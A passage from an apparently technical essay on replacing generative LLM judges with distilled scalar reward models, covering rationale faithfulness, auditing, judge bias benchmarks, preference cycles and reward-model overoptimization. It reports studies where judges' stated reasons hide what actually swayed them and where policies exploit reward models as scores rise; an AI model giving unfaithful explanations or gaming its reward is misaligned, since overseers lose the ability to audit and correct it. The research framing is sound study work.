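The best judge raised the score by 8.2 points and the best scalar model by 0.9. Skywork-Reward-V2 led the public ranking of reward models at the time, yet it barely raised the score. Size explains only part of the difference. The strongest judges have at least four times as many parameters as the scalar models, but the 1.7B judge also did better than every scalar model. The Llama judge's result shows that writing alone doesn't make a judge effective.

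On ordinary instructions, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. Aggarwal and colleagues had the 1.7B model judge its own answers in pairs. On one benchmark, the resulting policy won 43.9 percent of comparisons after a correction for length, against 43.0 percent for a policy trained with Skywork-Reward-V2. In creative writing, a policy trained with Athene-RM scored slightly higher than the self-judged one, 15.8 to 14.7.

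None of the scalar models in these experiments was a student of the 32B judge. To train that judge, the researchers had a 120B model mark 18,774 of the policy's answers as correct or incorrect, then gave the judge the usual reward for verdicts that matched. Training a scalar student on the same marks would have shown how much the written reasoning contributed. Without that comparison, the results show that a strong judge can be a much better source of rewards than existing scalar models, but not that distilling the judge would have lost the improvement.

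Using a judge directly also doesn't remove every mismatch with the policy. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 32B judge on answers from other models, the policy's score fell from 43.4 to 41.1 or 40.4, depending on which model supplied the answers. Both scores are below the 41.9 that the policy reached with the same judge without any special training. A judge fine-tuned on one kind of answer can thus have trouble with another, as a student can.

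### Safety classifiers at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on a similar choice for safety classifiers, which decide whether a message or a model's output breaks the rules. These classifiers block or flag content and don't supply training rewards, so the figures are only indirect evidence about reward models. A traditional classifier, much like a student reward model, learns from thousands of labelled examples and never sees the guidelines that the labellers followed. The alternative is closer to a generative judge, a model that reads the guidelines together with the content, reasons in writing and then gives its decision.

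OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that reason from guidelines, but acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still be more accurate, especially for more complex risks. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) repeats the point but gives no figures for it, because its accuracy tables cover only general language models and models that reason from guidelines. In the hardest test, a model had to apply several sets of guidelines to each text and got credit only if every decision was right. The larger open model succeeded on 46.3 percent of texts, and Safety Reasoner, the company's internal equivalent, succeeded on 52.2 percent.

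In some of OpenAI's launches before October 2025, this reasoning took up as much as 16 percent of total compute. To reduce that share, OpenAI runs small classifiers first and sends only some content to the reasoning model. The company considers the extra compute worthwhile partly because it can change the guidelines faster than it could retrain a classifier.

That advantage also applies to rewards. If the company in the medicine example decides that every answer about doses must mention kidney disease, it can add a sentence to a judge's instructions and continue training. A student has no instructions to edit, so the company would have to label new pairs under the revised guidelines and retrain it.

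### Whether training needs only the score

In a narrow sense, removing the rationale doesn't affect training, because the optimizer uses only the score. If the student gave every answer exactly the score the judge would give it, the policy would learn the same things.

The people running the training may need more than the optimizer does, because they have to notice when rewards go wrong and work out why. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend that developers keep the criteria a generative reward model writes, which explain why it assigned a reward and make later auditing easier. The third claim in the case for distillation covers only what the optimizer uses, so it omits this need.

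### Judges that supply the rewards in 2026

Some developers now accept the extra compute needed for a judge to write out its reasons. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, notes that the self-judging policy in *DeepSeek-V4* reduces the need for large-scale human annotation, although DeepSeek still needs rubric-guided evaluation data.

The shopping company Shopee had already made a similar change by late 2025. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), its judge reasons about the policy's answer and a reference answer, where one exists. The policy receives a reward of 1 if its answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. On Shopee's own test, the judge was right 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.3 percent for an earlier reward model of the same size, based on Skywork's. Differences in training data might explain that gap, but model size can't.

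Several research groups use judges to apply rubrics during training. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the policy is an agent that answers a question by searching for information and writing a report. A judge scores the report on every criterion of a rubric written for that question, and the weighted average of the scores makes up half of the reward. The rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tools. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also bases the reward on reasoning under an explicit rubric rather than on a function learned from examples.

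Developers can also reduce the cost by training a smaller judge that still writes out its reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models score answers on each criterion and takes the median. A moderately sized judge learns to match these median scores before it supplies rewards to the policy. This training directly supervises only the fields that a program can check, not the written reasoning.

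These examples show that direct judging no longer takes a prohibitive amount of compute, though not how common it has become. Longer answers are probably one reason. The summaries in the 2024 experiments averaged 164 characters, or about 40 tokens, so a judge's 61-token rationale was longer than the text it assessed. The policy in the experiments of Aggarwal and colleagues could write up to 4,096 tokens. A 500-token rationale adds only 12.5 percent to the tokens written for a 4,000-token answer, although each rationale token takes more compute if the judge is larger than the policy. The judge's share of the total is smaller still when an agent spends minutes searching before it writes a report.

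Saving compute and time remains a strong reason to train a student when answers are short, when the judge has to compare many pairs, or when a deployed system needs to score every candidate answer within a fraction of a second. In other cases, it is practical for a developer to have a judge write about the same answer that receives the reward. The company in the medicine example would then have had a rationale for the new answer as well as a score.

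## What legible, faithful and auditable mean, and how far the judge's own reasons qualify

The company could have read a rationale for the new answer, but that rationale might not have given the real reason for the reward. A reader can understand a rationale that had no influence on the verdict, and an auditor can sometimes catch a wrong reward that came with no rationale. The terms "legible", "faithful" and "auditable" are easy to confuse, so they need exact definitions.

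### Definitions

A reward is **legible** if it comes with reasons that a person can read. A judge's reward is legible because the judge writes a rationale, but the student's is not, since it is only a number, such as 3.1.

Stated reasons are **faithful** if they produced the verdict or the score. This is a causal claim, so reading the reasons isn't enough to establish it. If the judge preferred answer 2 because answer 1 gave a dangerous dose, then correcting the dose should weaken or reverse the preference, while cutting answer 2 from 230 words to 80 should make little difference.

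**Fidelity** is how closely the student's scores agree with the judge's verdicts on a given set of answers. When the judge compares answers in pairs, fidelity is the share of pairs in which the student gives the higher score to the answer the judge preferred. A student that does so in 930 of 1,000 pairs has a fidelity of 93 percent on those pairs, but its fidelity may be much lower on others. Fidelity compares only outputs, so it doesn't measure whether the two models reached them for the same reasons.

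A reward is **auditable** if an outsider with stated access can check it and find errors. The definition includes access because the same reward can be auditable for one person and not for another.

A rationale can also be *sound*, meaning that its reasons are true and matter to the quality of the answer. Soundness and faithfulness are independent. If a judge prefers answer 2 because it is longer, and its rationale gives length as the reason, the rationale is faithful but unsound. Most research on judges' rationales measures soundness, because researchers can do so by comparing rationales with human reasons, without experimenting on the judge.

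### Four hard cases

Suppose the company swaps the doses in its two answers, so that the short answer is now correct and the long one dangerous. The judge still prefers the long answer, but this time writes that it is more thorough. Its original rationale was legible and sound, since the dose in the short answer was wrong. But the dose had not decided the verdict, and nobody could have discovered that from the log.

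The true cause of a verdict may be something no reader can see. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the activations (the numbers a model computes between its input and its output) of 41 judges. Edits in the middle of the network changed the verdict, and the experiments located the pathways that carry position and length bias. An engineer with the judge's weights could show that such a pathway produced the preference for the long answer, but the cause would still be a pattern of numbers. A judge can also contain useful information that it doesn't report. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted simple predictors to a few dozen internal features of judges that were scoring summaries. These predictors usually agreed with expert ratings better than the judges' reported scores did.

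A student can have perfect fidelity for the wrong reason. The student that only counts words would agree with the judge on every test pair where the answer with the correct dose is also longer.

An auditor can also check some rewards that have no stated reason. Suppose the answer that scored 3.1 gives the wrong dose, and another answer to the same question gives the right dose but scores 1.1. A pharmacist can look up the dose and conclude that the student ranked the two answers wrongly. This check requires an independent reference, and no reference book can settle whether an answer's tone suits a frightened patient.

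Which of these checks an auditor can run depends on who the auditor is. The developer has the weights, the guidelines and the log, and can rerun the judge on altered answers or edit its activations. An outside evaluator may only be able to submit answers and read the results, so it could swap the doses but not trace a length pathway or rewrite a rationale halfway through a judgment. A regulator might be able to demand the log and the guidelines but be unable to run either model. It could then check the doses in a sample of answers, but not what caused any verdict.

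### Whether a reader can tell which reasons mattered

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to find the parts that affected its answer. The study covered reasoning traces, mostly on mathematical problems, not the rationales of reward judges. The result still bears on judges, because a rationale is also text that a model generates before it answers.

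Du and colleagues cut each trace at every step and had the same model continue from that point 50 times. They recorded how often the continuations reached the trace's original final answer. A step's actual importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that probability:

advantage = P(original answer, given the text up to and including the step) − P(original answer, given only the text before it)

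In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking remarks questioning whether it had made an error. The remark about the problem setup left the probability unchanged, while the one about the coordinates of point A uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it had moved the probability by more than 0.1. In the main test set, only 1.8 percent of steps qualified. To get the *judged* importance, they asked four language models to read the traces and rate each step's advantage from −1 to 1. They also fine-tuned the same four models as specialized critics. They scored each model on how well it ranked consequential steps above the others. Guessing would score about 0.02, and a perfect critic only around 0.5 to 0.6, because 50 continuations give an imprecise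 estimate of a step's true importance.

The best prompted judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling. The fine-tuned critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong final answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with right ones. Mistakes may be easier to spot than the step that made a solution work.

A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero if the model would have made the same calculation in nearly every continuation. However, the experiment shows that a reader can't reliably pick out the decisive step. If a judge's rationale mentions a wrong dose, a missing warning and a cold tone, a reader may not be able to tell from the wording which of them settled the verdict.

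A smaller experiment by Du and colleagues comes closer to judging. They asked a model whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 percent of the responses contained at least one consequential step, meaning a step that moved the answer. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but it gave the suggested answer 95 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of the responses contained a consequential step.

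### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

A judge that chooses between two answers at random is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, using HelpSteer3, a public collection in which expert annotators compared answers and wrote their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the core points from each judge's critique and compared them with the annotators'. The critique was flawed for 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 percent of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. Correct answers with invalid reasoning were very uncommon on mathematical problems, where a model can rarely guess the answer.

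In one example, the judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It wrote that both were factually correct and chose the one with the better structure. The annotator preferred the same answer, but because the other one contained historical errors.

Flawed critiques can be hard to recognize. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92 percent of the time when it could compare them with human critiques, but 73 percent of the time when it could not. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 86 to 49 percent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly warns that the outputs of language models used as judges often seem coherent and plausible even when they are wrong.

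In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the human annotators' reasons a judge finds. They used GPT-5 to split the annotators' explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points and kept the response pairs with three to seven points. Each of 19 models then listed five reasons and gave a verdict, and another model matched these reasons one-to-one with the human points. The best judges recovered only about 40 percent of the human points. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, since five reasons can match at most five points out of seven, and a judge may have good reasons that the annotators left out.

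Comparisons between judges are more informative. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's score for matching human reasons was almost 50 percent lower. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called Tips. Both judges correctly chose answer B. o3 noticed that answer A broke the limit and left out the name, matching three of the four human points. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for *stating* that its advertisements were under 100 characters, matching none of the human points.

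*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' comments into a reference rationale for each pair, then checked whether each judge had identified the same decisive factors as the reference. The table omits Gemini 3 Pro's own result because it would have been grading itself against its own references.

| Judge | Correct verdicts (%) | Correct verdicts with a mismatched rationale (%) |
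|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 79.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5 | 20.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| RRM-32B, trained as a judge | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Accuracy varies by less than 6 points in this study, while the share of mismatched rationales varies by 47 points. Stronger models generally do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of mismatched rationales is 12 percent in this study and 26 percent in the earlier one, although both used HelpSteer3. These percentages therefore depend heavily on how strictly the checker matches reasons, and they are better for ranking judges than for estimating how many rationales are unsound.

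The quality of the rationales also predicted what happened in reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues trained one policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B, which was slightly more accurate. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on other tests even as its rewards kept rising. Across all the judges they tried, the trained policies' average performance correlated at 0.947 with the share of pairs on which the judge gave both a correct verdict and a matching rationale, but only at 0.366 with accuracy alone. The sample was small and included several versions of the same two models. Still, the optimizer never used the rationales, so judges with sounder reasons were probably also giving better verdicts on the policy's new answers.

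Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues found that after such training, 62 percent of reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18 percent. In *RIGHTDIFF* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy only from 74.5 to 75.1 percent, while the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 10.8 to 22.5 percent. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, in proportion to how well the reasons matched a reference, accuracy rose to 77.7 percent and mismatches fell to 4.6 percent. A language model wrote the references, so part of the improvement is closer agreement with that model. A company that wants a useful log therefore has to consider how its judge was trained as well as how accurate it is.

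### Whether the reasons decide the verdict

Testing faithfulness requires changing something and observing the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, begin with a formal definition. Let X be the evidence in the texts, r the judge's ranking and e its explanation. The explanation is faithful if, once X is known, it carries no further information about the ranking:

P(r | X, e) = P(r | X)

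This definition fits a judge that explains its verdict afterwards better than one that reasons before giving it. Suppose a judge's rationale mentions the wrong dose in only some of its attempts, and the judge prefers answer 2 more often in those attempts. The rationale then helps produce the verdict, but the equation doesn't hold.

Tapwal and colleagues consider the definition impractical to test directly, because nobody can list all the relevant evidence. They test *cue invariance* instead. If C is an irrelevant cue, such as a label naming the source of a summary, then changing C should affect neither the ranking nor any measurable property φ of the explanation:

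P(r | X, C) = P(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Researchers showed judges the same summaries with correct, reversed and meaningless labels, and found that the explanations often shifted to suit the label. Cue invariance, which means that explanations stay the same when the labels change, is a weaker property than faithfulness. A judge that always chose the longer answer and always wrote about accuracy would pass the test because it ignored the labels, even though its explanations never mentioned length.

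In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges mention the cues that sway them. They gave six judges pairs of answers with invented labels, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, favouring the newer date overall, but GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned them in 46 and 57 percent of cases, but the swap still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points. In creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices moved by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the labels. These are older judges, and each test used only 100 pairs, but the larger shifts are hard to attribute to chance.

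A rationale that doesn't mention a cue may still be accurate in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint only to reject it. If one answer is dated 1950, a judge might look harder for outdated facts in it, and the ones it reports could really decide the verdict. But a reader of that rationale would not learn that the judge had checked one answer more closely than the other.

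A more direct test is to edit what the judge has written. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 open models on four tasks. In the task closest to judging, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items, each with a fixed weight, as true or false and then giving a total. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the total again. If the rubric determines the grade, the new total should match the new marks.

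Qwen3-32B's grade matched its own rubric in 85 percent of cases, and matched it both before and after the edit in 75 percent. For Gemma 2, a much smaller model, the figures were 58 and 22 percent. In fact-checking, where the model can often reach a verdict without its checklist, Qwen3-32B's match rate fell from 85 to 50 percent. The average drop was between 18 and 23 points on three of the four tasks.

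The models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, so the whole drop can't be due to models reasonably ignoring edits that contradicted the answer in front of them. Some of the drop came from arithmetic, since it usually shrank to less than 3 points when the models passed the edited rubric to a program that calculated the result. If a program calculates a reward from sub-scores, the reward follows from them by construction, but the judge may still have assigned the sub-scores for reasons it doesn't state.

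Without such a program, a judge's overall verdict can be only weakly related to its own sub-scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that fits a formula to predict the overall verdict from the sub-scores for each criterion. The best formula explained 74 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so a reader could infer little about the second judge's verdicts from its sub-scores.

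Rationales do have some effect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. On difficult comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B got much worse, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. The strongest judges, whose rationales are the soundest, may therefore depend on them least, reaching many verdicts without needing the written argument.

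### What an imperfect rationale is still good for

A rationale doesn't have to be faithful to reveal an error that a bare score would hide. Suppose the company's guidelines require a warning for patients with kidney disease, and the judge writes that an answer loses marks for failing to mention liver disease. Anyone who knows the guidelines can see that the judge has misread them. If the judge misstates the maximum dose, a pharmacist can correct it. Either mistake is worth investigating, even if the judge would have reached the same verdict without it.

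In one published example, the judge called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct, a claim that a historian could refute. In another, the judge praised an answer for announcing its character count, which suggests that the judge might not have counted the characters. Both verdicts were right, so a check of the verdicts alone would have passed them.

A rationale is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. A visible mistake is good evidence of a problem, but a judge can write a sensible paragraph about the dose even when its verdict depended on length. The rationale is also less useful when the judge writes only that one answer is "more detailed", because a reader can check almost nothing in that remark. Training on verdicts alone encourages such remarks.

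Before distillation, the company's judge was almost fully legible. Every verdict came with reasons in plain language, except where the company had averaged several judgments into a label that no single rationale explained. Those reasons were only partly faithful, and the company could not know how faithful without running its own experiments. A strong judge's reasons would usually have been sound and would sometimes have shaped the verdict, but an answer's length or position, or a stray label, could also have shaped it without appearing in the text. Replacing the judge with a scalar student therefore removes a readable account that helped people catch mistakes but did not fully explain why one answer won.

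## Where the student departs from the judge

Distillation removes the judge's rationale and changes some of its verdicts. An error in the student's score may therefore come from the judge or from the distillation.

### Inherited and introduced errors

An **inherited error** is a judge's error that the student copies. Suppose a medicine has a daily limit of 4 grams, but the judge treats it as 6. The judge prefers answers that give the limit as 6 grams, the labels record those preferences, and the student learns to reward the wrong dose.

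An **introduced error** is one that only the student makes. For example, the student that rewards length might give a high score to a long answer with a dangerous dose, although the judge preferred the correct dose every time.

A reader can find inherited errors in the judge's log. A pharmacist who reads a rationale praising "the correct limit of 6 grams" knows that the label is wrong and that the student may have learned from it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports tests in which wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so the rationale behind a wrong label usually contains a flaw to find. The log can't be used to find errors the student introduced, because every verdict and rationale in it may be right even when the student is wrong.

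Comparing the judge's accuracy with the student's puts bounds on how many of the student's errors are inherited from the judge and how many the student introduces. If the judge is right on 90 percent of test pairs and the student on 70 percent, the student has inherited errors on at most 10 percent of the pairs and introduced errors on at least 20 percent.

### RM-Distiller

Zhou and colleagues tested both the judges and their students on the same benchmarks, which makes this calculation possible. They trained two versions of the student from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. One learned from GPT-4o and the other from Qwen3-14B. The researchers kept only the prompts from 10,000 samples in a published preference dataset and had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters write new answers.

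The judge scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 10. The prompt forbade any explanation, so a log of this stage would contain only scores. A plain student then learned which answer had won, using the Bradley-Terry loss. RM-Distiller makes three additions:

- **Score margins.** The student learns the difference between the judge's two scores, using the squared loss described earlier.
- **Repaired answers.** Before making the minimal repairs described earlier, the judge compares the rejected answer with its own answer to the prompt and writes down what is wrong. Afterwards it scores the repaired answer with its criticism and the original score still in view. Without that context, the judge often gave the two versions nearly equal scores. The repaired pairs join the original ones in the training set.
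- **Language training.** While learning to score, the student also practises predicting the words of the judge's own answers. This is meant to stop it from losing its general command of language.

The complete loss is:

loss = (1 − α − β) × margin loss + α × word-prediction loss + β × KL(judge's word probabilities ‖ student's word probabilities)

Setting α and β to 0.2 gave the best results. With GPT-4o as the judge, the researchers had to set β to zero because they couldn't obtain the word probabilities.

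On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, GPT-4o scored 82.4 percent, its plain student 70.3, and the full RM-Distiller student 79.5. On IFBench, which tests whether a model recognizes answers that follow detailed instructions, the full student outscored GPT-4o, 57.9 percent to 50.8.

### Easy and hard pairs

The difference is much larger on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to separate content from style, than in the RewardBench averages. *RM-Bench* contains correct and incorrect answers to the same prompts. For chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the researchers prompted it to insert factual errors, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one right and one wrong.

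They then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. In the three *normal* pairs, both answers have the same style. In the three *easy* pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three *hard* pairs, the incorrect one does. For chat questions, concise correct answers average 40 tokens, while detailed, formatted ones average 423.

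In one example, a scalar reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect sentence.

A model that guessed would score about 50 percent on all three types of pair. A model that always chose the more elaborate style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100 percent on easy pairs, 50 on normal pairs and 0 on hard pairs. A score far below 50 on hard pairs therefore suggests that style is overriding content, since a model that had merely learned nothing would do better. Zhou and colleagues report these percentages:

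| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as judge | 83.8 | 70.9 | 48.2 |
| Plain student of GPT-4o | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |
| With score margins | 90.9 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| With repaired answers as well | 79.8 | 61.8 | 34.6 |
| With language training as well (full RM-Distiller) | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, as judge | 83.6 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| Plain student of Qwen3-14B | 89.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |
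| Full RM-Distiller student of Qwen3-14B | 87.2 | 66.3 | 34.6 |
| Plain student trained on the original pairs and labels | 81.7 | 64.5 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 69.6 | 49.4 | 34.3 |

The plain student of GPT-4o beats its judge on easy pairs and collapses on hard ones. A rough calculation shows how strongly it must depend on style. Suppose a model follows style in a share f of the pairs where the styles differ, and otherwise judges content with accuracy a. Then:

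easy = f + (1 − f) × a

hard = (1 − f) × a

Subtracting the second from the first gives f = easy − hard. For the plain student, f is 0.78 and a is 0.63, close to the student's score of 62.3 percent on pairs with the same style. For GPT-4o, f is 0.36. Real models combine many features rather than switching between two rules, but the calculation shows how a model can have some ability to judge content and still score 13.6.

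GPT-4o is right on 48.2 percent of the hard pairs and its plain student on 13.6 percent, so at least 34.6 percent of the hard pairs are introduced errors, which the student gets wrong and GPT-4o gets right. GPT-4o is wrong on the other 51.8 percent, and the student may have inherited many of those mistakes. The student's small size does not fully explain its errors, because the same 3-billion-parameter model scored 34.3 percent on hard pairs before this training, when it was only prompted to act as a judge.

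The choice of training pairs probably explains much of the difference. The answers came from four different models, so the better answer in a pair was probably often longer or better formatted too, and even a correct label could reward style. Zhou and colleagues also trained a plain student on the collection's original answers and labels, which they describe as ground truth, and it scored 43.2 percent on hard pairs. But both the answers and the labels had changed, so this result can't separate their effects.

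The repaired answers offer a cleaner test because GPT-4o was the judge both with and without them. Adding them raised the score on hard pairs from 19.0 to 34.6 percent but lowered it on easy pairs from 90.9 to 79.8 percent, while the score on normal pairs barely changed. The student relied less on style but was not noticeably better at judging content. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the repaired answers raised the hard score by less, from 25.3 to 30.3 percent. When the judge scored the repaired pairs without access to its earlier criticism, the hard score reached only 27.1 percent.

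### Six specific biases

Results on EvalBiasBench, a small benchmark that tests judges for six biases, are similar. The table shows percentage accuracy in two of its categories and overall. The familiar-knowledge category tests whether a model prefers an answer because it contains well-known facts or phrases.

| Model | Length | Familiar knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as judge | 44.1 | 79.2 | 70.0 |
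| Plain student of GPT-4o | 5.9 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Full RM-Distiller student of GPT-4o | 17.7 | 75.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, as judge | 47.1 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Plain student of Qwen3-14B | 11.8 | 75.0 | 47.5 |
| Full RM-Distiller student of Qwen3-14B | 29.4 | 50.0 | 63.8 |

GPT-4o prefers long answers, which makes it wrong on 55.9 percent of the length pairs. Its plain student is wrong on 94.1 percent, so distillation seems to have passed on the bias and strengthened it. In the familiar-knowledge category, GPT-4o is wrong on only 20.8 percent of pairs and the plain student on 75 percent, so most of the student's errors there must be ones GPT-4o doesn't make. RM-Distiller removes nearly all of the gap between student and GPT-4o in that category but leaves most of the length errors.

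The students' scores for length move in steps of about 5.9 points, which suggests that the category has only 17 pairs. Differences of one or two steps therefore mean little, but the overall gap of 40 points between GPT-4o and its plain student is too large to dismiss.

Even a student with these faults can improve a policy. Zhou and colleagues used students of GPT-4o to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. In runs with the GRPO algorithm and one set of prompts, the policy's length-corrected win rate on a general chat benchmark rose from 8.9 percent to 17.9 percent with the plain student and 20.1 percent with the full RM-Distiller student. Its answers also more than doubled in length with either student. GPT-4o judged this benchmark, so the results partly measure agreement with the students' teacher. In a separate customer service test, five human experts gave the starting model an average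 of 3.1 out of 5, the policy trained with the plain student 3.4, and the policy trained with the RM-Distiller student 3.5.

### What a single number cannot represent

Better pairs and longer training can reduce these errors. But however much data it is trained on, a scalar student has to place every answer on a single scale, which a judge that compares answers in pairs doesn't have to do.

Suppose the company's judge compares three answers about a medicine. As in Constitutional AI, the developers draw one principle at random for each comparison, and the judge applies it:

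| Principle | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and clarity. The judge therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 2/3. Every principle gives a consistent ranking, but the combined preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) constructs the same cycle from three people who each rank the answers consistently.

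Now suppose developers train a student on these preferences and include each pair equally often. If the favoured answer in a pair scores d points more than the other, the average loss for that pair is:

loss = −(2/3) log sigmoid(d) − (1/3) log sigmoid(−d)

The slope of this loss is sigmoid(d) − 2/3. Raising A's score widens its lead over B and narrows C's lead over A. At the minimum, these two effects must cancel:

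sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − 2/3 = sigmoid(r(C) − r(A)) − 2/3

It follows that r(A) − r(B) = r(C) − r(A). The same argument for B's score gives r(B) − r(C) = r(A) − r(B). All three gaps are equal, and because they always add up to zero, each of them is zero. The student gives A, B and C the same score and predicts a 50 percent chance for each pair, although the judge clearly prefers one option in each.

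The scores are equal only because the three answers appear equally often. Munos and colleagues prove that at the best fit, the student reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. If A makes up half of the sampled answers and B and C a quarter each, the average win rates are 0.50 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.54 for C. C's is highest because it is often compared with A, which it tends to beat.

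With A's score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are about 0.17 for C and −0.17 for B. The student therefore predicts that C beats B with probability 0.58, whereas the judge prefers B with probability 0.67. If B had been the common answer instead, the student would have ranked A first and C last, even though the judge's preferences are the same whichever answer is common.

Munos and colleagues state the general theorem that if no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer was sampled. Scores can fail to fit even when the preferences don't form a cycle. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.6, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that it prefers A to C with probability 0.69. A judge that instead prefers A to C with probability 0.95 still ranks the answers consistently, but no three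 scores can reproduce all three probabilities.

The theorem implies another cause of staleness, because the best-fitting student changes as the policy's answers change. Reinforcement learning can also turn small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three groups of people have preferences that form a cycle, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes changes the highest-reward policy from always giving one answer to always giving another. Munos and colleagues propose training on a model that reads two answers and returns a preference between them. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, such a model would not depend on how often each answer was sampled.

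### Optimizing against the student

During reinforcement learning, the policy moves toward answers that the student scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels.

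The gold model played the same role as a generative judge, although it wrote no critiques. The researchers defined its scores as correct, so the smaller models could not inherit errors from it and must have introduced every harmful departure themselves.

The researchers optimized a policy's answers against each student in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the student picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, the student's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score R with two formulas:

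best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, so it measures how far the policy has moved. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the student's errors reduce it. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gold score at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, no gain would remain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

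Larger students and more labels gave better gold scores. Students trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not exploit the student noticeably more. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

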